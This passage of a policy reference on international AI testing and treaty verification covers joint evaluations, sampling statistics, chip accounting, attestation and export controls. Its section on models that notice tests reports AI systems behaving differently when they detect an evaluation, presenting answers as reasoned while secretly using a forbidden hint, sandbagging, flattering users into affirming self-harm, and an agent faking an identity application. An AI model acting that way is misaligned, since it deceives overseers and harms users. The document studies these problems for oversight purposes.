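The two judges did worse at assessing agents. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human readers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Human readers also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

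This is a problem for the secure procedure described above. If only a total score leaves the sealed environment, software has to do the scoring, and nobody can catch its mistakes by reading the answers. Sealed tests are therefore better suited to tasks whose answers a simple program can check, such as the many hacking challenges in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. To judge whether an agent behaved responsibly, people still need to read at least a sample of what it did.

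The hacking tests also showed how settings affect a score. One model did worse when the testers raised its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, while the other hardly changed. Removing one of the agents' tools or rewording their instructions made no significant difference. One model used up its text allowance in about 81 percent of its failed attempts at the harder challenges, but doubling the allowance barely improved its success rate, so the limit wasn't the reason it failed.

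The language exercise was only partly designed to test how well different sites agree. Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and judged the results consistent enough to rely on a single run. That shows one institute can repeat its own work. Japan and Australia went further by running the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves on slightly different computing set-ups.

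Most of the other institutes translated prompts and scored answers that Singapore produced. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration" because Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures and had no documented right to repeat the evaluation. Kenya had more influence in the third exercise, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks. But a government asked to accept a result about a rival's model will want to run the test itself, not just score someone else's output.

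UK AISI (2026) lists ten members of the network, none of them Chinese. No Chinese body took part in the second or third exercise, although the institutes tested Mandarin. The closest comparable case with Chinese participants is Singapore's regional challenge, held in late 2024. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the partner institutes developed a method that other countries could easily reuse.

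At the December 2024 workshop that Concordia AI co-hosted in Singapore, some participants proposed going further, with shared environments for testing models and coordinated exercises to find dangerous capabilities. A Chinese laboratory could do something similar without an invitation, because Singapore published the prompts from the language exercise and both models have open weights. The laboratory could repeat the tests and compare its results with Singapore's.

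### Six successes or twelve?

Suppose two institutes each give the same model 100 attempts at writing working attack code. One sees 6 successes and the other sees 12. A newspaper could report that the second institute found the model twice as dangerous.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, assume that both institutes were measuring the same success rate. The best estimate of it is 18 successes in 200 attempts, or 9 percent. Dividing the observed gap by its expected random variation gives

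*z* = (0.12 − 0.06) / √(2 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 100) ≈ 1.48

By convention, a gap counts as more than chance if *z* is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time. Here, chance would produce a gap of at least 6 points about 14 percent of the time, or about 22 percent by an exact calculation, which is more cautious with small numbers. So the institutes have no good evidence that they disagree.

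The results don't show that the two institutes agree, either. They are compatible with the second institute's true rate being anywhere from 2 percentage points lower than the first's to 14 points higher. If the true rates were 6 and 12 percent, each institute would need about 360 attempts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

These figures also assume that every attempt is independent, which is often false. Repeated attempts at an easy task, for example, tend to succeed together. If an institute tries each of ten tasks ten times, and attempts at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, those 100 attempts provide only as much information about the model's general skill as 18 independent ones. Seah and colleagues found that going from five attempts per task to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty. After the first few attempts at each task, testers probably gain more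 by adding new tasks.

The choice of scoring rule can affect results even more than chance. A model that succeeds in 6 percent of independent attempts has a 46 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. One institute could report 6 percent and another 46 percent for the same model, and both would be right. Such inconsistent performance occurs in practice. In the hacking exercise, one model solved 45 of 79 challenges on some attempts and failed them on others.

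A common standard has to fix the number of tasks and attempts, the prompts, the tools, the scoring rule and settings such as temperature. It should also say how far two institutes' results may differ before they have to investigate. Members of the NAAIMES network have started work on the general problem. They reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to NIST (2026), and the network later issued a guide, *Best Practice* (2026).

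### Models that notice the test

More attempts reduce random error but don't help if the model behaves differently because it has detected the test. Casper and Mindermann report that some frontier models can now do this. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model often produced text saying that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. Casper and Mindermann also cite research from 2025 and 2026 on models that change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation.

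In the third joint exercise, one agent was asked to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number. It did so, while noting that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. It may have behaved worse because it treated the task as a simulation. The testers counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to treat its surroundings as fake. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer, though only looking safer could let a harmful model pass.

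This is one reason a passed test sets only a lower bound on risk. A model that fails a task a thousand times may lack the skill, but it may also have been performing below its ability, or the testers may have used poor prompts. Testers can also look for the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how readily a version of GPT-4o flattered its users, and the model then affirmed some people's unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

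Testers can make the test harder for the model to recognise by removing obvious cues and building tools that behave like real ones. In the third exercise, a simulated version of the code-sharing site GitHub was unrealistic because it did not accept ordinary search commands. Testers can also use a version of the model without safeguards, or make small changes to its weights or activations to see whether hidden abilities appear.

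Some testers also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This helps when the reasoning mentions the test, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognized it. Casper and Mindermann cite experiments in which models' outputs presented answers as the result of reasoning when the models had actually used a hint they were not supposed to exploit.

Several of these methods require more than ordinary queries, so a foreign institute with limited access will struggle to detect a model that is holding back in tests. The secure environment could make detection even harder, because a computer with no outside connection and a set of imitation websites may look like a test. Designers will have to make the environment more realistic without letting secrets leak.

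### What a proof can settle

Mathematics offers much stronger assurance, but mainly for ordinary software. Suppose an AI model writes a small program to stop an agent from spending more than $100 a day. The program keeps a running total, *s*, starting at zero. When the agent asks to pay an amount *p*, the program approves the payment and adds *p* to *s* only if *s* + *p* is at most 100.

Proving that *s* never exceeds 100 during the day is easy. The total starts below the limit, an approved payment can't take it above the limit, and a refused payment leaves it unchanged. The proof covers every possible sequence of requests, including those no tester would think of. For longer programs, engineers write the proof in a formal language and a separate program checks each step.

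Scientists in another country can check a program's proof on their own computers without trusting whoever wrote the code, even if a secretive company's model wrote both. They need to see the program, but not the model's weights.

But the proof covers only the property someone wrote down. If the agent asks to "pay" minus $50, the program approves the request and lowers the total, and the agent can then spend another $50. The proof is still correct, because *s* never exceeds 100, but real spending can reach $150. The programmers verified the system against a specification that was wrong. They also assumed that the computer would run the code correctly.

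A frontier model is far harder to certify. Nobody can yet write a formula for "does not help anyone build a weapon", because the same laboratory instructions can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker, and an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. Even with a formula, engineers would have to prove that a vast number of learned weights together satisfy it for any text a person might enter. According to Casper and Mindermann, researchers hope to get closer by turning parts of what a model has learned into ordinary code, or by building systems from smaller components that they can verify separately.

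Proofs could be useful sooner for the software that runs a secure test, because its function is narrow enough to define exactly. Engineers from both countries could try to prove that it releases only the agreed score.

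## How can one country check what another is training or running?

If a foreign institute tests a company's model and finds it safe, the institute's government still doesn't know whether the company gives its customers that same model, or whether a more dangerous one is being trained elsewhere. To find out, the government has to check computing done in another country on machines it doesn't own. This is called compliance verification, and it depends on the computing leaving evidence that outsiders can examine.

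### What an outsider can observe

Developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm onto a disk, but chips are physical objects and very few factories can make the best ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

Large numbers of chips also need buildings, cooling and electricity. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts and need power lines that a satellite can photograph. Eight chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens.

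Data centres also keep records of the programs they have run, and many people know what those programs were for. Baker and colleagues sort the available evidence into six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues chose layers that work largely independently, so if one fails the others may still catch a violation. They limit their claims to computing that uses thousands of chips for months.

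### Counting chips and chip-hours

The simplest check is an inventory. A country declares its AI chips and where they are, and inspectors visit to count them and install cameras that would show anyone taking chips away. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, governments could do this immediately if they let inspectors in. An inspection shows that the declared chips are present, but it also reveals the size and layout of the site, which an army or intelligence agency may want to keep secret.

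Inspectors would have to visit often or be based on site. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), so an annual inventory could be badly out of date. One model is America's nuclear regulator, which has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Another is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear technology to military use. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec 2026) compares each of the agency's methods with what verifying AI would require.

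Chips are harder to police than uranium because their owner can repurpose them by changing the software. The same chips can run a chatbot in the morning and train a model in the afternoon. Inspectors therefore need to check how the chips were used as well as where they are. In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors confirm as many entries as they can, then assess whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation.

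Suppose two governments cap any single training run at 10²⁵ operations. A modern chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so a run at the cap takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days, enough for three such runs. If inspectors confirm what the chips did for 97 percent of that time, about 650,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. That is less than a tenth of the time needed for a run at the cap, so the site cannot have broken the limit on its own.

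The margin of error may be harmless at one site, but eleven such sites across a country would together have about 7.1 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for a violation if they can train one model jointly. Scher and Thiergart expect training spread over many sites to become easier, and warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

Power meters help show how much work the chips did in total, but the UN board notes that such devices cannot verify what the chips calculated. Inspectors need other methods to confirm the entries in the register.

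### Signed statements from chips

One method is attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign fingerprints of its software and of the model's weights. The verifier can then tell which program and model the owner used without seeing either.

Attestation can also show roughly where a chip is. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The owner doesn't have to admit inspectors or give an exact address.

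Much of the technology is already on sale. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, which combines attestation with secure enclaves like those proposed for sealed tests. Harack (*AI Verification*, 2026) thinks these features are probably good enough for commercial models. He would not rely on them to protect state secrets, because companies designed them for commercial use and the United States and China are more capable than ordinary attackers. The UN board also doubts that they are secure against every attack a state could make.

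Anyone who extracted the secret key could sign false statements that the verifier could not tell from true ones. Scher and Thiergart therefore think location checks probably require better protection against tampering than chips have now.

### Re-running part of the record

Verifiers can rely less on the owner's chips if they repeat some of the work themselves. A training run consists of many small updates to a model's weights, so its owner can divide the record into segments, each with a snapshot of the model at the start and end. The check has four steps.

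1. During training, the owner publishes a fingerprint of every snapshot, along with fingerprints of the data and code for each segment. These are cryptographic commitments, which reveal nothing but prevent the owner from rewriting the record later.
2. After training, the two sides draw some segments at random. Each side can seal a secret number, and they open both and combine them, so neither controls the draw.
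3. The owner supplies the original files for those segments, and the verifier checks that they match the fingerprints.
4. A trusted computer starts from the first snapshot, repeats the training in that segment and compares the result with the second snapshot.

If the results match, the owner did the declared calculation, or at least had a genuine record of it. Someone has to explain any mismatch.

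Random sampling makes this affordable. If a fraction *p* of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 1 percent of a training run's segments are false and the verifier re-runs 300 segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. This chance hardly depends on the length of the run. If the run has 100,000 segments, the verifier repeats only 0.3 percent of the work.

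| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 re-runs catch one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

A 95 percent chance of detection is a strong deterrent because, by the calculation at the beginning of this reference, cheating would be worthwhile only if the gain were more than 19 times the penalty. Small violations are much harder to catch, and whether they matter depends on the agreement. A false record of 0.01 percent of a run is too small to hide much training, but it might hide a brief use of forbidden data.

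The calculation assumes that the records cover all the computing. If the owner also trained a model on unrecorded chips, the verifier could re-run every segment without detecting that training. It also assumes that the owner committed to the records before the draw, that there are many more segments than re-runs, and that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If re-runs exposed false segments only half the time, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 95 to 78 percent.

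A re-run must also never make an honest segment look false, which is difficult to guarantee. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so two honest runs may not match exactly. Suppose this makes 1 percent of honest segments fail to match. An entirely honest owner would then have a 95 percent chance of at least one mismatch in 300 re-runs, the same as the cheat in the example. The verifier needs either chips that reproduce results exactly or a tolerance that both sides have agreed on and tested. Baker and colleagues also want better tests for data and code designed to make a false record look genuine.

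Finally, the trusted computer has to handle the owner's weights, data and code. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, maintain and guard together. Neither side could take the other's files out of it. Re-running is fairly simple, but rivals do not yet have a data centre like this to do it in.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof would make the neutral data centre unnecessary. The owner runs a calculation and attaches a short mathematical proof that it followed the declared steps, using the model and data the owner had committed to. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the private files or trusting the chip.

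Much of a neural network's computation is adding up long lists of products. A verifier can check a sum of about a million terms (2²⁰) without adding them up. The network's owner answers 20 rounds of random challenges, and each answer must be consistent with the one before. An owner who started with a false total would almost certainly fail one of the checks.

The difficulty is that the proof takes a long time to make. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the published systems and measures six of them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving that it processed one text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) takes more than 13 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning, a light form of additional training, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Checking such proofs generally takes seconds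 or less.

If full training had the same overhead, proving a three-month run on the same chips would take 250 years. More chips could share the work, but the owner would need about a thousand times as many to finish the proof in three months. One company says it has a much faster system, which produces and proves 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-weight model, but Xia and colleagues note that the claim comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

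It may be more practical to prove claims about a finished model than about its training. One system certifies that a finished model achieves a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose, and the computation this requires does not grow with the length of training. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations the system covers takes a little over two minutes. This could help with a treaty about what a finished model can do, but it would not show how much compute went into making the model.

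### Watching what enters and leaves

A verifier could use network devices to check data centres whose chips cannot attest to anything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes devices that would sit on every data link between an AI data centre and the outside world. They would take fingerprints of everything passing through and send only those to the verifier. The verifier could later pick some fingerprints at random and require the owner to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where a computer would check the data against the declared work.

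The design does not require a processor that both sides trust. The fingerprints leave through an optical fibre with a splitter, a passive part that sends a copy of the light to the owner. The owner can then confirm that only the correct fingerprints went out, but cannot alter them. Using the same formula as for training segments, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would detect misreporting of 0.1 percent of the records with 96 percent confidence.

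They assume that guards and cameras rule out any other connection to the building. Even then, the device catches forbidden work only when someone tries to send the results out. Monitoring traffic between the chips inside would reveal more about the calculation, but also more of the owner's secrets.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method, limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could still carry the text that a running model takes in and produces, because text takes up little space. Even if each token travels with 200 bytes of overhead, a link of one gigabit per second can carry about 600,000 tokens a second. But a group that helps to train a model with 100 billion weights may have to exchange an update for each weight. At two bytes per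 weight, each exchange would take about 27 minutes over the same link, and training normally needs one every few seconds.

The limit would leave chips suitable for serving customers but poor at working together on large training runs, and inspectors would not need to see any code. It would become less useful if engineers found ways to train with much less communication, which Harack and colleagues assume in their planning will happen.

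### Satellites, spies and whistleblowers

A government can use satellites and spies without the other side's permission. Satellites can show construction and power supplies, while agents and intercepted messages may reveal what goes on inside. Arms control treaties from the 1970s onwards helped to legitimise this monitoring, which both sides were already doing, by allowing it and prohibiting interference with it.

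Intelligence is most useful for checking whether a declaration is complete. But a photograph of a data centre shows little about the program running there, and Harack and colleagues think intelligence work cannot give reliable, continuous knowledge of a rival's computing. Intelligence is also hard to use as public evidence, because a government may have to choose between proving its accusation and protecting its source, and other countries may doubt a claim they cannot examine.

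Whistleblowers can report a project's purpose, which power meters cannot measure. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

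The sampling formula gives a rough estimate of the chance that someone will report a violation. If 300 people know about it and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, that chance is again 95 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. Real employees' decisions are not independent, because a government can choose the most loyal people and threaten them all at once. Automation may also reduce the number who need to know. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any such agreement takes effect.

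A report still needs checking, which inspectors could do by interviewing staff or searching a building. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at a site. It also gives member states the right to request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No country has ever used that right, so its existence alone is not evidence that governments would act on a tip about AI.

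These methods can also do harm. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. He warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression. Baker and colleagues have similar concerns and would restrict whistleblowing schemes to narrow subjects and keep reports out of public view.

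### How ready are these methods?

Five surveys written between late 2024 and mid-2026 broadly agree that governments could start with people and physical inspections, and that most technical methods need more work. They differ on how long that work would take and which methods to trust most.

| Survey | Available now or soon | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Chip features, network devices and sensors, all probably possible to circumvent until research advances |
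| Harack and colleagues | Checks on pooled resources; confidential computing on some chips | Rules about what data centres compute, which they expect to be verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip counts and inspections | The vast majority of methods, which need years of research |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Amount, use and location of compute, at least in part | New features inside chips, which would take a few years |
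| Scher | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, signed statements by staff | Checks on how chips are used |

Harack and colleagues sound the most confident. They write that many AI agreements could be verified today, but they mainly mean agreements to share knowledge or pool resources. They say that rules about what data centres may compute cannot be verified today, and they expect detailed limits on AI in weapons to remain very hard to verify even after five years of effort.

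The surveys disagree about how far verification can rely on people. Baker and colleagues argue that each of their six layers could verify compliance on its own if governments implemented it fully, although they say the effectiveness of the three that rely on people is unclear. Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on staff, whom they consider potentially unreliable and a security risk. Their view is safer for a treaty between the United States and China, because a country cannot make a frightened engineer talk, but it can inspect a device again if it doubts the result.

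Researchers also disagree about whether to build the technology into chips or into separate devices. Baker and colleagues think that features inside chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Harack and colleagues see value in existing chip features but no obvious solution to the problems of adding new ones. They prefer separate devices, which they say engineers might design, build and install within months. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one kind of secure processor, which could be added to existing chips, would take less than two years to design and test.

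Some of the disagreement is about what counts as ready. Engineers may finish a prototype in months, but installing it in most of the world's data centres takes longer, and it must then withstand attacks by hostile experts.

The surveys also share many experts. Aaron Scher wrote or co-wrote three of them, Miles Brundage co-wrote two, and both joined Baker, Harack and others at the discussion that informed the UN brief. The papers by Baker, Harack and Scher list no authors at Chinese institutions. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese specialists would accept.

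### What engineers have built

By mid-2026 a few groups had moved from writing surveys to building and testing equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network monitoring with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site with H100 chips where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

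Lucid's arrangement is more informative because its attackers do not answer to the builders. However, the public account comes from Amodo, a company that works on verification equipment, and it gives no results for either project. Amodo also reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

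The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a related technique. They examined each other's code and ran it on private data from several organisations, without showing one another the data. Harack thinks companies could use the approach at scale today. Cankaya and colleagues had published a specification for their network device but not a working version. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts.

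None of these projects names a Chinese partner. Xia and colleagues, who measured the resources that mathematical proofs require, all work at Shenzhen University and list no foreign co-author. Chinese and Western researchers have written texts together, such as the Singapore Consensus, but these are not trials of equipment. The two groups' work on devices is more like the seismology that countries did separately in the 1970s than like the Joint Verification Experiment.

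Researchers in Beijing and California could run a joint trial without a frontier model or the latest chips. Each team could train the same small open-weight model, insert false segments into some of the records, and see how many the other team finds. They would also learn how often genuine records fail to match on different machines. Both governments would need that figure before either could treat a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

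### What the checks could miss

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because almost every technical method works only on chips inspectors know about. Tracking chips from the factory should help more than searching for buildings, but inspectors cannot easily account for chips sold before an agreement began.

The amount of computing needed to reach a given capability is also falling. Finke notes that a cap on training compute does not stop progress, because developers keep improving their data and algorithms. If efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a developer who stayed within the cap could match a model that originally needed eight times as much compute. To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to cut the cap to an eighth of its original level and monitor much smaller sites.

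Research needs even less computing power. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Developers need far more chips to learn whether a promising idea works at full scale, so inspectors are more likely to notice its large-scale use than its invention. A treaty that restricts large training runs is therefore much easier to check than one that restricts algorithmic research.

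Even at a declared site, a Chinese inspector has reason to wonder whether an Nvidia chip has hidden functions, and an American inspector would have the same doubt about a Huawei chip. Cold War specialists proposed checking inspection instruments by taking apart a randomly chosen copy. But an advanced AI chip has billions of parts and a secret design, and Harack and colleagues say that nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished chip without destroying it.

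One proposal is to put the checks in simpler devices outside the chip. These do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could make them together in an older factory, with specialists from both sides watching every step.

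## How do export controls and other laws limit joint work?

American, Chinese, European and Singaporean scientists may legally do much AI safety research together if they intend to publish it. The law restricts them mainly when a project needs advanced chips, secret test material or a partner that a government has blacklisted. Universities and companies often avoid much joint work that the law allows.

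### What American law counts as an export

The US Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the technical knowledge needed to develop, make or use something. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who needs a licence based on the item, the destination, the recipient and how the recipient will use it.

US export controls can apply to information shared inside the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a visiting Chinese citizen, US law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent US residents, so two Chinese citizens in the same laboratory may have different rights to see the same file.

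BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers usually need a licence to send them anything the regulations cover, even ordinary items. In December 2024 BIS added 140 organisations in one day, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). In 2025 it listed Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Researchers from the academy still contributed to that year's Singapore Consensus, because a listing restricts what people may supply to an organisation but doesn't stop them from talking to its staff or writing an open document with them.

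Most academic work is exempt from these controls because it is fundamental research. This is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes the resulting knowledge and software from the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them.

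The exemption covers a project's results, but not equipment, or controlled knowledge or software that someone supplies to the project. A sponsor may read a draft to check that the researchers haven't accidentally revealed its secrets, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent. If the researchers let a sponsor veto their findings, they lose the exemption until the veto ends. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption* adds that the researchers must not have agreed to limit the team to certain nationalities.

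Some university guidance on the fundamental research exemption is stricter than the regulation. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* says the exemption does not cover research outside the United States or collaborations with listed organisations, but the regulation's definition of fundamental research contains neither limit. A university may have good reasons for caution, but its researchers could easily mistake its policy for the law.

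The exemption fits safety testing badly because examiners often have to keep their questions secret, and questions they never intend to publish do not qualify. Examiners may still not need a licence, since most ordinary software can go to an unlisted Chinese university without one. But someone then has to check the software against the control list, and a cautious university may prefer to drop the project.

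### Four years of chip rules

The current chip controls date from 7 October 2022, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making them. BIS has since spent much of its effort closing gaps in the controls. After Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 and also issued *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In December 2024 it extended its control over products made abroad with American technology.

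In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for chip purchases and controlled the weights of some closed models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It blocked and then allowed sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the stronger H200.

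Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to restrict this, which took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). If a data centre will not or cannot identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier had this knowledge.

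A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would take more than a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Eight H100s, enough for many safety tests, use about 1 percent of the limit. But the limit applies to the total that a data centre or group of linked data centres provides to such companies, so a small research project could share a site that already exceeds it.

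The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

### Agreements, grants and visas

The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 and renewed it many times. They let it lapse in August 2024, then signed a narrower version that December. The new version covers basic research between government agencies and leaves out critical and emerging technologies such as AI. Universities can work with Chinese partners without the agreement, but it would not support an American agency that wanted to fund joint tests of AI models.

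Other limits apply to people and their grants. A 2022 law bars American scientists who take part in "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research grants. For years, the United States has also restricted visas for some Chinese postgraduates and researchers whose institutions have ties to China's policy of combining military and civilian technology (InfoCom, *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* ["China overtakes the US in employing top AI researchers"], 2026). A Chinese scientist could therefore be allowed to receive a Berkeley team's code but be unable to visit the team.

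### Rules in China, Europe and Singapore

China restricts exports of some AI technologies, and its Data Security Law requires official approval before "important data" leaves the country. State Council Order No. 841, in force since 15 September 2026, also allows officials to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that "may thereby endanger the nation's industrial security or technological security" (translation from National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*).

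Macau Daily Times' *China tightens exit controls, citing security and fraud risks* notes that this provision sets no maximum length for a ban. Officials can also withhold notice if telling the person might harm national security or a criminal investigation, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026). So a researcher might first learn of a ban at the airport.

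The Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator says the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. The order does not forbid researchers to travel or collaborate. But officials have published no guidance on what endangers "technological security", and Beijing had reportedly already stopped some senior AI engineers from going abroad, partly because it feared Western companies would hire them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). A Chinese engineer invited to explain an unpublished testing method in Singapore would have good reason to ask for written permission first.

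The European Union's dual-use regulation controls goods, software and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. It exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which it defines more narrowly than American law defines fundamental research, excluding work aimed mainly at a specific practical goal. Research to develop a test that companies will use to decide whether to release a model probably has such a goal, so European researchers would be safer publishing it and relying on the public-domain exemption. Chinese organisations can join many projects in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, usually with their own money, but the EU excludes them from projects that develop products close to market.

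Singapore has no general duty to enforce American export controls, but its prosecutors can act against deception. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about where computer servers would end up. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. These cases make it harder for Singapore to act as a neutral host for talks between both sides on shared testing, because it now needs American permission for many of the chips it would use.

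### Companies and conferences

Developers restrict access to their models more than export law requires. OpenAI blocked users in China from its API in 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies, including those based outside China, citing legal and security risks. The strongest models are even harder to access. Dong complains that access to Mythos depended more on an institution's geopolitical camp than on its safety record.

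Her complaint is partly justified, because a company that shuts out Chinese examiners loses people who might find faults in its model. But a developer cannot easily tell an examiner from someone copying the model's abilities through distillation, since both may send thousands of carefully chosen questions. An agreed list of examiners would help, though the developer would still have to trust whoever wrote it.

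A private organisation can mistakenly restrict research more than the law requires, as NeurIPS did with rules that its organisers withdrew after four days. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the conference's handbook refused even peer review to sanctioned organisations. The handbook linked to a government search tool that also covered the Entity List and a list of companies with alleged ties to China's military. AI News' *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026) notes that American law restricts business with these organisations but has no rule against publishing their papers or letting them attend conferences.

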